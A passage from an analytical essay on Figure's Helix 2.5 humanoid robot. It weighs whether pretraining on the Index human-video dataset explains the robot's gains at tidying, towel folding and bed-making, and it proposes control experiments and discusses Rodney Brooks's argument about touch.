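Pretraining may also help simply by leaving the weights close to a good solution, so that fine-tuning needs fewer demonstrations, even if the network has learned nothing specific about bedrooms or dropped towels. If that is how it helps, the advantage should shrink as the task-specific data grows, because with enough demonstrations, training from random weights will also reach a good solution.

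In experiments by Li and colleagues, adding cooking video helped a robot with demonstrations from five places as much as adding demonstrations from five more places. The gain was smaller when the robot had demonstrations from only three places. With the video, that robot succeeded 41.7% of the time, about the rate estimated for 7.2 places without video, so the video was worth about 4.2 extra places. The estimate assumes that success rises in a straight line between the results for five and ten places.

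So adding the video helped as much as adding four or five places, or as much as multiplying the number of places by two to two and a half. Video should add a roughly fixed number of places if it works by covering more rooms, but multiply them if it makes every demonstration more useful. Li and colleagues' numbers fit both explanations, but the difference would show with more data. At 50 places, five extra would hardly be noticeable, while a doubling would be like having 100.

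Figure could run this test by fine-tuning both of its starting points on demonstrations from, say, 5, 20 and 80 places. The result would also show how much a competitor could achieve without Index. Such a competitor could still record demonstrations in many homes without bringing a robot, for example with hand-held devices like those used for *RDT2*.

### Why a humanoid may gain more than a wheeled arm

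Figure argued in Project Go-Big that humanoids can learn directly from everyday video because "their perspectives and kinematics mirror our own". Someone making a bed looks down at the quilt, sees both hands in the lower half of their view, and shuffles sideways along the wall. Figure 03 is about as tall as a person and can do all of this. A wheeled arm with a camera at waist height sees the scene from a different angle and may not fit beside the bed. Part of the video shows movements that robot can't make.

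The embodiment gap is smaller for a humanoid, but several differences remain:

- People often spread a quilt with one quick flick and let the air carry it. A slower robot has to drag the quilt into place, which is a different movement and probably a rarer one in the videos.
- A person can lean across the bed with one knee on the mattress. A robot that weighs 61 kilograms and has to keep its balance may need to walk round instead.
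- People move their eyes without moving their heads, so even a head-mounted camera doesn't record exactly where they were looking. A camera on the chest is further still from the robot's view.

Physical Intelligence is less keen than Figure on building robots to resemble people, and each company's view suits the hardware it uses. Physical Intelligence lists humanoids among several ways of making human and robot data match, and argues that such methods tend to improve transfer but reduce generality. Its own arms with grippers did learn from human video, but only after broad pretraining on robot data.

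To measure how much the humanoid body helps, Figure would have to fine-tune the same two starting points on a wheeled robot with two arms and compare the gains from pretraining on each robot. The success rates wouldn't be comparable, since one robot may have better hands. Figure could study the viewpoint separately by moving the humanoid's main camera to waist height and recording the demonstrations again. If the viewpoint matters, Index should then help less.

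### Would any large pretraining have worked?

It may also be that any large pretraining would beat random weights, and that human video has little to do with the 48-point gain. Pretraining in general almost certainly accounts for part of it. In the water-pouring experiment, pretraining on ordinary pictures was enough to make a useless policy work well.

But human video has also greatly improved models that were already pretrained on other video or pictures, as in *HumanScale* and *EgoScale*, though it made little difference in *EgoStudy*. So human video can add something that general pretraining lacks, but nobody can say how much of Figure's gain comes from this.

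Besides running the missing comparison with a vision-language model, Figure could pretrain its own network on other kinds of video, with the same number of hours and the same training method:

| Pretraining video | What a large gain in the 30 homes would suggest |
|---|---|
| Sport and street scenes | Almost any large pretraining helps |
| Walks through homes in which nobody touches anything | Room coverage or visual features explain much of the gain |
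| Index videos from restaurants, shops and factories only | General movements and recoveries explain much of the gain |

The last two are the most informative because house-viewing videos show many beds without anyone making them, while videos of restaurant kitchens show people working with their hands where there are no beds. Figure already has the workplace videos. To train on the house-viewing videos, it would need a pretraining method that doesn't depend on locating hands.

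### How much of Index shows the tested chores

Index already contains the three chores, so the base model may have effectively practised them, which would also make the result less impressive. Figure says none of them makes up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data. 腾讯科技 takes this to mean that the model drew on a much wider range of human behaviour and didn't just learn the chores by repetition.

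A small percentage of a huge dataset is still a lot of video. At the August upload rate, 1.90% of one day's uploads would be

$$0.019 \times 43{,}200\ \text{hours} \approx 820\ \text{hours}$$

By comparison, Figure used about 500 hours of teleoperated robot data for the first Helix. If making a bed takes three minutes, 820 hours would show about 16,400 beds being made.

At a maximum of 1.90% per chore, the two rough guesses for accepted video, 52,000 and 520,000 hours, would allow up to about 1,000 or 10,000 hours of each chore. This is only an illustration, because the 1.90% applies to the data Figure trained on, which is smaller than the total it received.

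A 1.90% share would also be large compared with other tasks. Figure counts 373 tasks in every 1,000 hours. If they all took equal time, each would get 0.27%, so a chore at the 1.90% limit would have about seven times the average. Figure may also count closely related activities, such as folding T-shirts or changing a duvet cover, as separate tasks, in which case they would fall outside the 1.90%.

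The test is still fair, because the homes were new to the robot and it had to turn what people do into movements of its own. The overlap matters more for predicting how well Helix will do at a new chore. If the gain depends on thousands of videos of the same chore, Index will help with laundry and dishes but do little for jobs that people rarely film, such as rehanging a curtain. In the *EgoVerse* experiments, human data helped reliably only when there was robot data that closely matched it, which gives some reason to expect that limit.

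The best test would be to remove all bed-making from Index, pretrain again and repeat the trials for all three chores, with towels and toys as controls. If overlap explains the whole gain, bed-making should fall from 67% towards the 11% achieved without pretraining, while the other two stay about the same. If broad experience explains it, all three should hardly change. With 140 trials per policy, a fall of less than about 11 points could be due to chance.

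To remove the videos properly, Figure would have to search its captions and embeddings as well as the task labels, because a clip labelled "tidying the bedroom" may well include someone making the bed. It should probably also do a second run without related activities, such as changing sheets, to find out how similar the activity in a video has to be to the task for the video to help.

### What video leaves out: touch and force

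The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that human video can't teach a robot to use its hands well, however much a company collects. He wrote the essay shortly after Figure announced Project Go-Big, and names the project as an example of what he considers a mistake.

Brooks starts from the great successes of machine learning, such as systems that recognise speech, label images or generate text. These all learn from data that engineers first put into a suitable form. For speech and images, this relied on decades of work on recording and transmitting sounds and pictures so that people could make sense of them elsewhere. Nothing similar exists for touch, which we can't yet properly record, store or replay. Yet human dexterity depends on it. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them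 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles and takes four times as long, although she can still see everything.

A bit of physics shows what the camera misses. To hold an object of mass *m* between two fingers without dropping it, each finger has to press with a force of at least

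$$N \geq \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ measures the friction between finger and object. For a 200-gram wine glass and a $\mu$ of 0.4, that is about 2.5 newtons. A grip of 3 newtons and one of 15 look the same on video until the glass breaks.

Pulkit Agrawal, who works on robot hands at MIT, takes a similar view of manipulation. He argues that most robots follow instructions about where to move, whereas people handle things through forces (Woods, 2025, *Force-Centric Dexterous Robotic Manipulation with MIT CSAIL Associate Professor Pulkit Agrawal*).

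A robot could learn from video of people where to reach and in what order, and then learn how hard to grip during fine-tuning, when its own sensors are available. Kareer and colleagues divided the learning similarly. Their model learned when to close the gripper from robot data alone, and human video still improved its results. Figure also has the hardware for this approach. Its *Scaling Helix* describes an earlier parcel-handling policy that received force measurements as "a basic sense of touch", and Helix 02 took input from fingertip sensors. It is unknown whether Helix 2.5 does too.

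This reply has a weakness. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's point that people who control robots remotely usually can't feel what the robot touches. The robot's fingertips may record every force during a demonstration, but the operator chooses each movement by sight, so the touch data does little to help a policy imitate those movements. Figure may need operators who can feel the forces, or a robot that learns to grip by trial and error.

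Brooks has a commercial interest here, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. His argument also allows for some success without touch. He quotes Holson, who explains that folding towels needs neither strong wrists nor sensitive fingers. A robot can pinch, pull and spread the cloth, check its grip by sight and be off by one to three centimetres. Helix 2.5's 62% on towels is therefore only weak evidence against Brooks's argument. Figure's account of an earlier Helix folding laundry describes subtler skills, such as tracing an edge with the thumb, but that robot also worked from vision and language.

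Figure could test whether touch contributes anything now by disconnecting the fingertip sensors, if Helix 2.5 uses them, and repeating the trials. Testing Brooks's claim would require a chore that people can't do well with numb fingers, such as buttoning a shirt. If pretraining on video helped as much with that chore as it did with towels, the result would seriously weaken his argument.

### What the three chores leave untested

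腾讯科技 reports that Figure chose tidying, folding and bed-making because they require perception, walking, two-handed work and whole-body control at the same time. For example, the robot has to move to get a better view of a toy, and *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* points out that a robot arm fixed to a table never faces that problem.

The toys, towels and bedding in Figure's test are all light, and most mistakes with them are harmless. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up again, so recovering from mistakes is especially valuable in this test. It would help much less if the robot dropped a full saucepan.

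The chores also have the same goal in every home. All the toys go in a basket, and the pillows go at the top of the bed. Real households differ in where things belong, and video from other homes can't show a robot where a particular family keeps its mugs. Physical Intelligence's dresser task partly depended on knowing where things belonged, because the robot had to put jewellery and hair ties in the right containers, but people had filmed themselves doing the task in the same bedroom.

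Putting away wine glasses would make a good fourth chore. Index probably contains plenty of examples of people doing it. The robot would have to grip the glasses without breaking them, it couldn't recover from dropping one, and in each home it would first have to find the right cupboard.
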